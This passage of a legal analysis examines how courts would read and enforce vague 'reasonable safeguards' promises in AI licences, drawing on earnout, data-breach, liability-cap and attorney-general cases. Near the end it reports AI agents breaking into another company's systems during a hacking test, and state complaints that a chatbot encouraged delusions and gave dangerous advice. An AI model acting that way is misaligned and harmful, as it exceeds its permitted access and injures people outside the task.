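Of the three cases, *Himawan* comes closest to reducing a vague clause to what the parties already do, though trade custom had little to do with it. The objective standard gave the sellers almost nothing because it required only what a sensible buyer would want to do anyway. The same reasoning would be worse for the customer in a safety clause, because much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people other than its developer.

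Alexion paid $400 million for Syntimmune in 2018 and promised up to $800 million more as an antibody for autoimmune diseases passed eight milestones. In April 2020 it moved most of the antibody programme's money to drugs that would help it keep its promise to investors to launch ten products by 2023. AstraZeneca bought Alexion in July 2021 and expected $500 million in recurring savings. That December Alexion ended the programme, citing worrying data from a trial in healthy volunteers.

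Zurn agreed with Glasscock that no real company was a close enough match, and she also used a hypothetical one. But Alexion's contract allowed it to consider only the factors that typical companies consider. Its launch target was "an idiosyncratic corporate initiative", so moving the money breached the contract, although the sellers could not prove that this caused them a loss. Ending the programme was also a breach, because the clinical trial had recorded no serious side effects and a typical company would have gathered more data before giving up. The sellers won damages for this second breach. Goodwin's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million* (2025) reports that the damages came on top of $130 million that Alexion already owed for a milestone it had wrongly refused to pay.

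Her opinion answers part of the collapse argument. The sellers had pointed to the effort Alexion put into the drug before cutting back. Zurn held that Alexion was "not bound by what it has done in the past", since the contract did not define reasonable efforts as past practice. Its earlier conduct was only evidence of what a similar company would do. The progress four competitors were making with similar drugs was also evidence, and it counted against Alexion. If all four had also cut back, the sellers' case would have been much weaker.

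The contract in *Fortis* should have been the easiest for the buyer, because its clause was inward-facing. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion and promised up to $2.35 billion more for regulatory milestones, none of which it reached, according to Arnold & Porter's *Lessons From Johnson and Johnson v. Fortis* (2026). J&J had to treat Auris's robots only as well as it treated its own comparable products, but the contract specified that these were *priority* products. J&J had made one of the robots, iPlatform, compete with a robot it was already developing, and then combined the two projects. The trial judge found a breach and fraud, and awarded the sellers more than $1 billion. She found no breach over the other robot, Monarch, even though J&J had "diminished aspects" of that programme, according to Thompson Coburn's *Lessons from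 Recent Decisions on Earnout Disputes* (2024).

In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), written by Justice LeGrow, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the finding that J&J had breached the contract. The contract listed ten factors that J&J could take into account, which according to Arnold & Porter allowed it to adjust its efforts above a baseline. But because the contract referred to priority devices, J&J could not demote the robots whenever profits or competition favored doing so. The contract therefore measured J&J's efforts on iPlatform against its own usual practice for a defined group of other products, and J&J could not change that record after the event.

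The court reversed on a separate point that matters to any customer relying on unwritten terms. The FDA had closed the simpler approval route that the contract named for the first milestone. The trial judge held that the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which Delaware courts read into every contract, required J&J to take the harder route. LeGrow held that the covenant fills gaps left by events the parties could not have anticipated, and that they could have foreseen this one. About $300 million of the damages had depended on the trial judge's ruling on the covenant, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*.

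Lawyers generally regard outward-facing clauses as better for sellers. In these three cases, sellers lost under one outward-facing clause, won under another, and won the largest award under an inward-facing clause. The facts explain some of this, because the oesophagus drug had already failed its main trial. The rest comes from the wording, especially which companies or products the judge must use for comparison and whether the promisor may count its own convenience as a reason.

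### Six weeks, then two

Suppose that when the bank signs its licence, the Provider and its rivals all test new models for six weeks. Within a year the rivals have cut this to two weeks, and the Provider does the same for its next version. Fraudsters then use a flaw in that version to extract account details. Assume that the clause covers new versions and that testing is one of the "safeguards".

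If the standard is the Provider's past practice, the Provider is in breach, because two weeks of testing is less than six. The bank would rely on the word "maintain", which can mean keeping up what is already there. But the clause does not mention the Provider's past practice, and Zurn refused to hold Alexion to its earlier conduct without wording to that effect. The Provider could also object that weeks are a poor measure if better tools now let it run the same tests in two weeks.

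If the standard is the Provider's current practice, the Provider has not breached it, and could hardly do so unless it had tested this version less than its other recent models. To establish that standard, the Provider would need to show a course of performance, and one short test is not enough. Four short tests that the bank knew about and accepted would be much better evidence.

If the judge looks at rivals' practice on the day of release, there is no breach. That is the natural reading, since neither side would want safeguards frozen at the level of the signing date. The bank could argue that a recent cut in testing by a few companies has not yet become a "standard", but Bernstein's cases suggest that an employee's assurance that everyone now tests for two weeks might defeat that argument. The bank also could not expect a Delaware court to imply a six-week minimum, because anyone could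 have foreseen that competitors might shorten their tests.

*A cost-benefit test.* Suppose each week of testing costs the Provider $1 million, and the chance that a serious flaw survives is 10% after two weeks, 5% after four and 4% after six. If such a flaw would cost the bank $5 million, the third and fourth weeks save an expected $250,000 and cost $2 million, so the Provider can reasonably stop at two. But if the Provider has 30 customers like the bank, and the same flaw would cost them a combined $150 million, the third and fourth weeks save an expected $7.5 million, well above their $2 million cost. The fifth and sixth weeks save only $1.5 million, which is less than they cost. The reasonable test therefore lasts four weeks, which matches neither the old practice nor the new one, and the Provider is in breach.

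The result therefore depends on whose losses count. In *Himawan*, Glasscock considered only the buyer's interests, while Hand's formula uses the gravity of the injury, whoever suffers it. The bank has a reasonable argument for the larger figure, because the specimen clause promises safeguards against "misuse of the Model", which is broad enough to include misuse that harms other customers.

Even then, the bank might recover nothing. On these numbers, four weeks of testing would still miss half of the flaws that two weeks would miss. The bank has to show that adequate testing would *probably* have caught this flaw, and an even chance is not enough. It would need evidence about the particular flaw, for example that the Provider had scheduled a test for it in the third week.

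Because the specimen clause does not refer to the Provider's own habits, a judge would most likely ask what a reasonable developer would have done. The rivals' two weeks of testing would be strong evidence of that, and the bank would have to explain why they were all wrong. It could try to show that they cut their testing to keep up with one another, even though the tests had not improved. In negligence, competitive pressure would carry little weight as an excuse under Hand's reasoning. Under wording like Alexion's, the excuse might succeed, because any typical developer would face the same pressure.

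## What can a court do about a breach, and who can ask it to?

Suppose a judge finds that the Provider broke the specimen clause, perhaps by testing the Model for two weeks when a reasonable developer would have taken four. The bank will want money, and it may also want an order that makes the Provider improve its safeguards. "Reasonable and appropriate" may be certain enough for an award of money but too vague for an order, and other clauses in the licence will probably limit the award to a small part of the bank's loss. The bank's customers are not parties to the licence, so they usually can't get either remedy under it. State attorneys general can sue without a contract, and several of them sued OpenAI in 2026.

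### Orders to comply

American and English courts order a party to perform a contract only if damages would be inadequate, and they want clearer terms for such an order than for an award of damages. Section 362 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook reproduces, rules out specific performance or an injunction unless the terms are "sufficiently certain to provide a basis for an appropriate order".

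According to Chest of Books' *Sec 106 Uncertainty In Equity And At Law*, a passage from an old American treatise, a contract can be definite enough for damages but too indefinite for specific performance, because the decree must specify exactly what the defendant has to do. If the judge in a damages claim gets wrong what was reasonable, the Provider pays too much or too little, but a defendant that disobeys an order is in contempt of court and risks heavy penalties. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure therefore requires every federal injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do or stop doing.

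English judges have similar worries. In *Co-operative Insurance Society v Argyll Stores* (1997), a supermarket company had promised in a 35-year lease to keep its shop open during the usual local business hours. It closed the shop because it was losing money. The Court of Appeal ordered the company to reopen, but the House of Lords reversed the order and left the landlord with damages. Lord Hoffmann distinguished between ordering someone to achieve a result, such as finishing a building, and ordering someone to carry on an activity. A judge can look at a finished building once, but the parties may return to court repeatedly to argue about whether the defendant is carrying on an activity properly. Lord Hoffmann also noted that the promise to trade did not specify the level or even the kind of trade. Maintaining reasonable safeguards is also an activity, and the specimen clause does not specify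 their level.

### The order against LabMD

The Eleventh Circuit gave the problem its fullest American treatment in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018). The case concerned a regulator's order rather than a contract, but the order used almost the same words as the specimen clause, and the judges tested it by the standards that apply to injunctions.

LabMD was a laboratory that tested medical samples for cancer. In about 2005, against company policy, someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer. Millions of people used the same network, and from July 2007 to May 2008 any of them could have downloaded a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 patients. Tiversa, a security firm, found the file and offered to sell LabMD its help, falsely claiming that other people were already searching for and sharing it. LabMD refused and removed LimeWire.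 Tiversa later arranged for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to receive the file.

The FTC began proceedings in 2013 under a statute that prohibits unfair business practices. Its case went beyond LimeWire, alleging that a series of omissions, from poor staff training to outdated operating systems, added up to a failure to provide "reasonable and appropriate security". An administrative judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not shown that anyone had suffered, or was likely to suffer, substantial harm. The FTC's commissioners overruled him in 2016 and ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards appropriate to its size and activities. The order was to last at least 20 years.

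The Eleventh Circuit set the order aside. Judge Tjoflat imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD's programme lacked some measure, "x". In his example, LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. The order gives the judge no basis for choosing between them, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by the "clear and convincing evidence" that contempt requires. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the court was managing LabMD's business. Tjoflat also thought it might be unconstitutional to penalise a company for disobeying such an imprecise command. The penalty could reach $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing violation.

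The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's careless security had been unlawful and objected only to the remedy. It did not hold that reasonableness is too vague a basis for liability. On that reasoning, the bank could recover damages for a breach of the specimen clause but be refused an order that repeated the clause's words.

The decision is open to criticism. The FTC's order required the programme to include five things, among them a risk assessment and regular testing, and required an independent professional to assess the programme every two years. The court called the five items equally vague and did not discuss the independent assessments, which might have given a later judge a firmer basis for a decision than two opposing experts. Choosing between experts is also less unusual than Tjoflat made it sound, since judges hearing damages claims do it all the time, although they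 need only find one side's account more likely.

Boshell warned in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"* that the ruling could undo a long line of FTC orders with similar wording. The FTC responded to the ruling by writing more detailed orders. In January 2020 the head of its consumer protection bureau said new orders would contain more specific requirements, such as yearly staff training and encryption, and gave *LabMD* as one reason.

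The bank should therefore ask for a narrower order than one requiring reasonable safeguards. Tjoflat suggested that an order telling LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs would have been easy to enforce. The bank could similarly ask the judge to order the Provider to repair the flaw the fraudsters used, or to keep a particular feature switched off until it has. Referring to an outside body would also help. The New York Court of Appeals was able to order the sale in *Cobble Hill* because a government department had already set the price.

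### Which losses count

If the bank settles for money, most technology contracts will bar it from recovering some kinds of loss altogether. They usually exclude consequential damages, meaning losses beyond the value of the promised performance. The Eleventh Circuit's *Silverpop Systems, Inc. v. Leading Market Technologies, Inc.* (2016) shows how much such an exclusion can remove from a claim.

Silverpop ran an email marketing service called Engage. Leading Market Technologies (LMT) uploaded the addresses of people who had registered for its software, and by November 2010 Silverpop was storing 495,591 of them. That month hackers broke into Engage and accessed the data of 110 of Silverpop's 1,500 customers. LMT said that its list had lost all its sale value because no reasonable business would now buy it. After Silverpop filed a claim against LMT, LMT counterclaimed for negligence and breach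 of contract.

The negligence claim failed for two reasons. LMT's expert pointed out weaknesses in Silverpop's intrusion detection system, but LMT offered no evidence of what companies in that business ordinarily did, so the judge had no standard to measure the weaknesses against. The economic loss rule also barred the claim. Under that rule, a party to a contract who suffers purely financial loss normally has to sue on the contract. LMT argued that the list was its separate property, but the only duty to protect it that LMT could identify came from the contract.

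The contract claim looked stronger, because Silverpop had promised to hold LMT's confidential information "in strictest confidence", which is much firmer than "reasonable safeguards". The judge never decided whether Silverpop had broken this promise. He assumed that the list was confidential and had become worthless, and asked what kind of loss that was. LMT had paid for email marketing, and storing the list safely was not the purpose of the agreement, so direct damages would be the value of the marketing service. The lost value of the list was consequential, and the contract excluded consequential damages "in any way relating to this agreement".

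LMT relied on an agreed exception for breaches of the confidentiality section, but that exception applied only to a separate clause capping Silverpop's liability at twelve months' fees, so the exclusion still applied in full. LMT also argued that the exclusion had expired with the contract, because it was not on the list of sections that survived termination. The judge disagreed, because a clause about remedies is not an obligation that ends with the contract, and LMT's rights were in any case fixed when the breach happened.

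If every loss from a leak is consequential because the contract was mainly about something else, the promise of strictest confidence has almost no financial value for the customer. The Provider would make the same argument against the bank, that the bank was paying for answers to customers' questions and its fraud losses came from breach of a side promise about safeguards. Another court might disagree. The Eleventh Circuit adopted the trial judge's order in a short unpublished decision, which later panels need not follow, and the order applied Georgia law. English judges have traditionally read "consequential loss" more narrowly, as unusual losses that the defendant would not have expected without special knowledge. On that reading, the bank's payments to defrauded customers would probably be direct losses, because they are the natural result of leaking bank account details.

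### Caps and their exceptions

A liability cap limits total damages, whatever the kind of loss. Lindquist and Prywes, in *Ironclad or Leaky Sieve*, describe a typical consulting contract that caps the consultant's liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Contracts for AI services often have similar caps. To recover more than the cap, a customer has to find an exception in the contract or the governing law.

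*Princeton Community Hospital v. Nuance* (2020), a ruling by a federal court in West Virginia, depended on an exception in the contract. Nuance's software was connected to the hospital's network, and in June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Nuance to the hospital and encrypted its computers. The hospital claimed about $6.8 million, after insurance. Nuance had promised "appropriate safeguards" for patients' information, but the contract excluded consequential loss and capped each year's liability at what the hospital had paid that year.

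Neither limit applied to "tangible property damage" that Nuance caused by negligence while providing services at the hospital's premises. The hospital alleged that the attack had destroyed its computer systems, and Judge Faber refused to dismiss the case because this could mean damage to the machines themselves. He left the question of the cap for later, and doubted that the negligence claim would survive a fuller hearing because it overlapped so much with the contract. Nuance also invoked a clause excusing events beyond its control, blaming war or terrorism, and he wanted evidence before deciding that too.

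The exception depended on a physical effect, not on how badly Nuance behaved, so the hospital could not have used it for a theft of data that left the computers working. According to HIPAA Journal, the same malware reached the computers of Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system, through a trusted network connection with Nuance. Heritage Valley sued, but a federal court dismissed the suit in August 2020.

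Exceptions for gross negligence do depend on behaviour, and sometimes the contract contains one. In *Clorox v. Cognizant*, the household products company Clorox alleged that Cognizant's service desk had reset passwords improperly and ignored warning signs before a cyberattack. Their 2013 agreement capped damages, but not for gross negligence or breaches of certain duties about data. According to Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a California court refused at the start of the case to strike out Clorox's claim for about $380 million. The law firm thinks this gives Clorox leverage in settlement talks whatever happens at trial, but adds that market terms have changed in some ways since 2013.

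In some places the law itself supplies an exception for gross negligence. Mayer Brown (2013), writing about outsourcing contracts, notes that states define gross negligence differently and that the result depends heavily on the facts. In New York's leading case, *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a dispatcher at an alarm company had ignored signals from a Manhattan skyscraper where a fire had broken out. The Court of Appeals held that the company could not rely on a contractual limit if it had been grossly negligent, which meant conduct close to intentional wrongdoing or recklessly indifferent to other people's rights. English law has no equivalent rule, so a judge would read the cap as written, although a customer on the Provider's standard terms may be able to argue that the cap is unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977.

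### Delta's claim against CrowdStrike

The largest pending test of these exceptions arises from a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released to its Falcon software on 19 July 2024, which crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and puts the cost at $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, less $50 million that it saved on fuel (Stempel 2025, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*).

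CrowdStrike typically gives its customers a vague warranty that its cloud services will perform consistently with "general industry standards", according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of its annual report. Its contract with Delta excluded consequential damages and capped liability. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the cap to keep any award in the "single-digit millions", while Delta is asking for at least fifty times as much.

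Delta therefore alleged gross negligence. Lawyers quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* said that the allegation, if proved, would override the limit. In May 2025 Judge Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia let the claim proceed. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error by trying the update on a single computer, and the judge noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong". She also allowed a narrowed fraud claim and a computer trespass claim, the latter because Delta said it had opted out of automatic updates.

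Reporters disagreed about who had won. Stempel, for Reuters, wrote that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) emphasised the losses, especially the judge's refusal to accept Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule. The judge wrote that two sophisticated companies could have agreed to avoid the rule. Both articles are fair. A Georgia judge can dismiss a claim at that stage only if it is certain to fail, so the decision gives little indication of whether Delta can prove gross negligence. The parties were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike filed its annual report in March 2026.

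CrowdStrike has argued that Delta made the disruption worse by using outdated systems and refusing help, since other airlines recovered sooner. If a court agrees, Delta could lose part of its claim even without the cap.

The incident still cost CrowdStrike about $178 million over two financial years, after insurance, according to the same report. Hardly any of that went to customers as compensation. CrowdStrike described its settlement offers to them as immaterial and expected its insurers to cover all of them. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025) found little lasting effect on sales, and Delta kept using Falcon.

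### A $50 million loss on a $2 million contract

Suppose the bank pays the Provider $2 million a year, and the licence excludes consequential damages and caps liability at twelve months' fees. Fraudsters exploit the Model, and the bank loses $50 million: $40 million repaid to customers, $9 million in profit lost when some of them leave, and $1 million in fees wasted during the six months when it had to keep the Model switched off. Assume that the Provider clearly breached the specimen clause and that the breach caused the whole loss.

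The wasted fees are direct damages and the lost profit is not. The repayments could be either, depending on whether the judge follows *Silverpop*.

| Which limits apply | Bank recovers if the repayments are consequential | Bank recovers if the repayments are direct |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion and cap | $1 million | $2 million |
| Exclusion only | $1 million | $41 million |
| Neither | $50 million | $50 million |

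The middle row is the position LMT had negotiated. There, an exception to the cap can be worth $39 million or nothing, depending on how the judge classifies one item of loss. To reach the bottom row, the bank would need an exception that removed both limits, such as one for gross negligence.

The limits also weaken the Provider's incentive to prevent a breach. Take the filter from the earlier example of Hand's formula, which cost $200,000 a year and cut the annual chance of a serious fraud from 10% to 2%. With $50 million at stake, the filter prevents an expected loss of $4 million a year, so going without it is plainly negligent. But if the Provider can never owe more than $2 million, the filter saves it only $160,000 a year in expected damages. The Provider would be $40,000 a year better off on average leaving out the filter and paying the bank whenever the bank won.

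An exception to the cap for gross negligence changes that calculation. If the Provider skips a precaution it knows is justified, because the cap makes skipping it cheap, a judge might call that reckless. If losing the cap would cost the Provider another $48 million, a chance of just over 1% that a court would lift it makes the filter worth buying. These figures leave out reputation, legal fees and the chance that the bank never finds out why the fraud succeeded, but they suggest that an uncertain exception can influence a company even if claimants rarely succeed under it.

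A low cap on damages can also help the customer to get an order. In *AB v CD* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that a limit on damages can make damages an inadequate remedy, and so justify an injunction keeping a contract alive until arbitrators decide the dispute. The bank could make this argument against the Provider, but it would still have to ask for a precise order.

### Ending the contract

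The bank can also stop paying and leave, which requires no calculation of loss and no drafting by a judge. But it can be hard to know whether the breach is serious enough. In *Hongkong Fir Shipping v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha* (1962), a company had hired a ship for two years, and the owners had promised that it would be fit for ordinary cargo service. Its old engines and incompetent engine-room crew led to some 20 weeks of repairs in the first seven months, and the company cancelled. The English Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so. A ship can be unseaworthy in trivial or disastrous ways, so the right to cancel depends on whether the breach deprives the customer of substantially the whole benefit of the contract.

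A promise of reasonable safeguards can be broken by anything from a late software patch to a complete failure. A bank that cancels over a breach that turns out to be minor has itself broken the contract. After the hack, LMT treated its contract as "suspended" instead of cancelling, and used the service without paying. The contract had no provision for suspension, and Silverpop eventually cut off LMT's access and sued for the fees. A clause that lets the bank terminate for any failure of a named test would remove the risk of wrongful cancellation.

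### People outside the contract

The bank's customers lost their money first, and the bank may never repay some of their losses, but they did not sign the licence. Under section 302 of the Restatement, an outsider can enforce a promise only as an "intended" beneficiary. Letting the outsider enforce the promise must fit what the parties intended, and the promise must either discharge a debt owed to the outsider or be meant to benefit them. Anyone else who gains from the promise is an "incidental" beneficiary and cannot sue.

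The specimen clause promises safeguards "against misuse of the Model" and does not mention account holders. Account holders would argue that a bank buying a system to handle customer accounts must have meant to protect its customers. The Provider would answer that the bank meant to protect itself from having to repay them. The Provider probably has the stronger argument, since businesses rarely intend to give thousands of strangers a right to sue. Its argument would be much weaker if the clause promised safeguards "to protect Customer's account holders."

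England, Wales and Northern Ireland have a similar rule under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. An outsider can enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term purports to benefit that person and nothing shows that the parties meant otherwise. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, so "account holders" would be enough. Commercial lawyers routinely add a sentence excluding the Act. Even when the Act applies, the promisor can generally rely on the defences it would have had against the other party, so the account holders might only be able to share damages capped at $2 million.

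People who benefit from a government contract can't always sue to enforce it, even though governments are supposed to act for the public. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled against a county that tried. Drug manufacturers that want Medicaid to cover their products must sign an agreement with the federal health department, promising not to charge certain hospitals and clinics more than a ceiling price. Santa Clara County, in California, ran some of these facilities and sued Astra and other manufacturers for overcharging, arguing that the agreements existed for its benefit.

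The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Congress had made the health department responsible for enforcing the ceiling and had not let hospitals sue under the statute. The agreements only recorded the manufacturers' consent to the statutory terms, so Justice Ginsburg reasoned that a suit on the agreement was in effect a suit on the statute. Thousands of separate suits would also have made it harder for the department to run the programme consistently.

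The reasoning fits a safety promise that legislation requires a government to obtain. It fits less well if officials negotiated their own term, as they have in some contracts for AI models. But under the Restatement, members of the public usually cannot claim damages from a government contractor unless the contract provides for it, so someone harmed by a badly safeguarded government system would probably have to sue in tort instead.

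Tort claims have their own obstacles. Passengers stranded by CrowdStrike's update had no contract with the company, and sued it in Texas for negligence and public nuisance. In June 2025 the judge in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* dismissed the case because a federal statute, the Airline Deregulation Act, displaces state-law claims related to airline services. According to CrowdStrike (2025), the judge held that the Act applied even though the passengers had sued a software company and not an airline. Their appeal was pending in March 2026. Because the ruling depends on a statute about airlines, it would not stop the bank's customers from suing the Provider, but they would still have to show that the Provider owed them a duty of care.

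### Disputes in private

Arbitration further narrows who can rely on a breach. If the licence sends disputes to arbitrators, the English Act makes an outsider with rights under the contract arbitrate as well. An award won by one customer does not benefit the others. If the bank proves in confidence that the Provider's safeguards were inadequate, another bank that lost money through the same flaw may never hear of the award, and has to prove everything again with its own experts.

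A public judgment can spare later claimants from having to prove the same point again. Since *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), federal judges in the United States have had discretion to hold a defendant to a finding that it fully contested and lost in an earlier case, even if the new claimant took no part in that case. One public finding that the Provider's safeguards were unreasonable could therefore expose it to claims from every customer who was using them at the time. That gives a Provider with many customers a strong reason to prefer arbitration and to settle cases it might lose in open court.

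An arbitration clause does not bind public authorities that have not signed it. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court let a federal agency sue an employer in court on behalf of a worker who had agreed to arbitrate. A state attorney general could make the same argument when suing an AI company on behalf of its customers.

### Attorneys general and published promises

US state attorneys general can sue companies for misleading statements about their products under consumer protection statutes that prohibit deceptive business practices, without showing that anyone had a contract. A statement on a website can be enough, so a company can be liable for misleading safety claims even if it kept them out of its contracts. The attorney general can usually seek an injunction and a penalty for each violation, up to $2,500 under California's Unfair Competition Law. A liability cap in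 the company's contracts doesn't apply, because the state never agreed to it.

Vagueness is a defence here too. Courts treat general boasts as "puffery", meaning sales talk that no sensible buyer takes literally. "We care deeply about safety" is probably puffery, but "we test every model for risks to children before release" is a factual claim that evidence can disprove. How far puffery protects AI companies is still uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports a Delaware decision in which Chancellor McCormick refused to excuse as puffery a company's false claims, made to attract investment, that its AI was a working product. That was a private fraud case between business parties, and consumers are likely to get at least as much protection.

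OpenAI is the main defendant so far. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. Their complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people contemplating suicide or violence. OpenAI replies that its protections for different age groups lead the industry. The dispute resembles a contract case about industry standards, but the states only have to prove that what OpenAI told the public was misleading, so being no worse than its competitors would not be a complete defense.

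California's suit, filed on 16 November, is about OpenAI's conduct more than its advertising. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court will therefore probably have to decide what safeguards were reasonable. If any of the states wins and asks for an injunction, it will also have to say precisely what OpenAI must change, which the FTC failed to do in *LabMD*, at least in courts that take the same view as the court in that case.

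### The commitments in OpenAI's restructuring

Attorneys general can also obtain promises before anything goes wrong. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In 2025 it wanted to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. On 28 October 2025 Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection that listed a series of commitments, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The main safety terms were these:

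- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of its shareholders.
- The nonprofit keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can require extra safeguards or stop the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and can observe the company's board meetings.
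- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must be people who do not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give notice of significant changes to its governance.

Most of these terms specify who decides, but not how safe a model must be. That makes them much easier to enforce than the specimen clause. A judge could order OpenAI to admit Kolter to a board meeting, or to obey the committee's decision to halt a release, without deciding what safeguards are reasonable.

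The attorneys general are most likely to ask for such an order. Bonta has a signed document to rely on, and both offices can use their general powers over charities if the nonprofit neglects its purpose. Delaware law also allows shareholders to sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purposes properly, but normally only if they hold at least 2% of the shares. The nonprofit and Microsoft qualify because each received more than a quarter of the company. Ordinary users do not qualify, and under charity law they can generally only try to persuade an attorney general to act.

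The commitments are weaker when the committee fails to act. If it approves every model, it has still used its power as the terms allow, even if its judgement is poor. An attorney general who thought a release was dangerous would have to show that the directors had considered something other than the mission. That would take internal emails or minutes that record a commercial motive, or an account of one from someone inside OpenAI.

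## What would a court measure a frontier AI company's safety promise against?

OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general give no rights to a company that buys access to its models. That company has only its contract, and a leading developer's standard terms would not include the specimen clause. They would include promises about data security, sometimes a warranty that the product works as documented, and a long list of duties for the customer. A bank with enough bargaining power might still negotiate for safeguards "consistent with industry standards". A judge would then have to decide which standards those were. Several could qualify, but most cover how a company manages risk without specifying how safe its models must be.

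### What the developers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard contract for businesses that use its Claude models, contain a section on "Trust and Safety". Almost all of it binds the customer. Anthropic's own promise there is to comply with the laws that apply to it in providing the services.

Anthropic also has to protect a customer's confidential information as it protects its own, and with "no less than reasonable care". Confidential information includes everything the customer submits to the Model and all of the Model's replies. The clause measures Anthropic against its own practices but also sets an external minimum. It would help the bank if fraudsters tricked the Model into revealing account details. Anthropic would answer that the bank chose to give the Model access to those details, and that the leak happened through the bank's own account, for which the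 terms make the customer responsible.

Otherwise Anthropic supplies the services "as is" and disclaims every implied warranty, including any that might arise from course of performance or trade use. The bank therefore could not argue that developers test their models so regularly that testing had become an unwritten warranty. The bank could probably still use trade practice to interpret an express promise by Anthropic, because the disclaimer covers only implied warranties.

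The closest match to the specimen clause is in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence), which sells the Grok models, promises "commercially reasonable" measures to protect customers' content from loss, misuse and unauthorised access. It says it will choose them in line with industry standards, the sensitivity of the information and the current state of technology. A judge would have plenty to compare this with, since companies have been securing data for decades and the courts in Patco's and Choice's cases have shown how to examine it. But the promise covers only data, so SpaceXSI would not have broken it if Grok helped someone plan an attack without leaking anybody's content.

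SpaceXSI also warrants that its services will perform materially as its technical documentation describes. If they don't, SpaceXSI can try to fix the problem or let the customer leave with a refund of unused fees, and the customer has no other remedy. The warranty excludes failures that result from the model's inputs or outputs, which could cover most customer complaints about a chatbot.

In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI gives a similar warranty about documentation and promises to comply with published security measures, which it can change. If a change materially weakens security as a whole, the customer may end the contract, but only within five business days. In its earlier *Business Terms*, OpenAI promised to review its security programme "as aligned to industry best practices and our own policies and procedures". That phrase leaves unclear whether industry best practices or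 OpenAI's own policies prevail if they differ.

Like AWS, OpenAI is stricter about scope when it is the buyer. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) requires a subcontractor to apply its safeguards to every system, process and staff member that handles confidential data.

### What they ask of their customers

Anthropic's customers must follow its usage policy, decide whether each output suits their purpose, arrange human review where appropriate, and warn their own users that the model's factual claims may be false. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), customers could lower the safety settings only if doing so was "necessary and appropriate" for their use. At the start of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Google says it expects users to behave in a "responsible, legal, and safe manner".

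OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a vague safety clause for agents, the AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. It requires "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including clear instructions, suitable limits and a review of what the agent does. This is close to the specimen clause, except that it binds the customer. Suppose the bank connects an agent to its payment system, and a thief persuades the agent to send him money. The arbitrator might never consider OpenAI's safeguards, because the bank would first have to defend its own supervision. Nobody has settled how many of an agent's actions a person should check, so the bank would be arguing from the weaker position about what the clause required.

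The developers can also enforce their customers' duties much more easily than customers can enforce the developers' duties, because a customer has to bring a claim and prove it. If Anthropic reasonably believes that a customer is breaking the usage policy, it can suspend access without owing anything for the resulting losses. SpaceXSI can block particular inputs or outputs without notice. OpenAI protects customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but withdraws the protection if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. This sanction is even simpler, because an arbitrator can decide whether somebody switched off a filter without working out what was reasonable.

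Some of these duties could cost the customer more than its contract is worth. SpaceXSI caps most liability on both sides at twelve months' fees, but it does not cap a customer's liability for breaking the acceptable use policy. The customer must also cover SpaceXSI's losses from third-party claims related to any product the customer builds with SpaceXSI's models, including claims by the customer's own users. If the bank's account holders sued SpaceXSI in tort, SpaceXSI could ask the bank to pay.

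### What a breach would be worth

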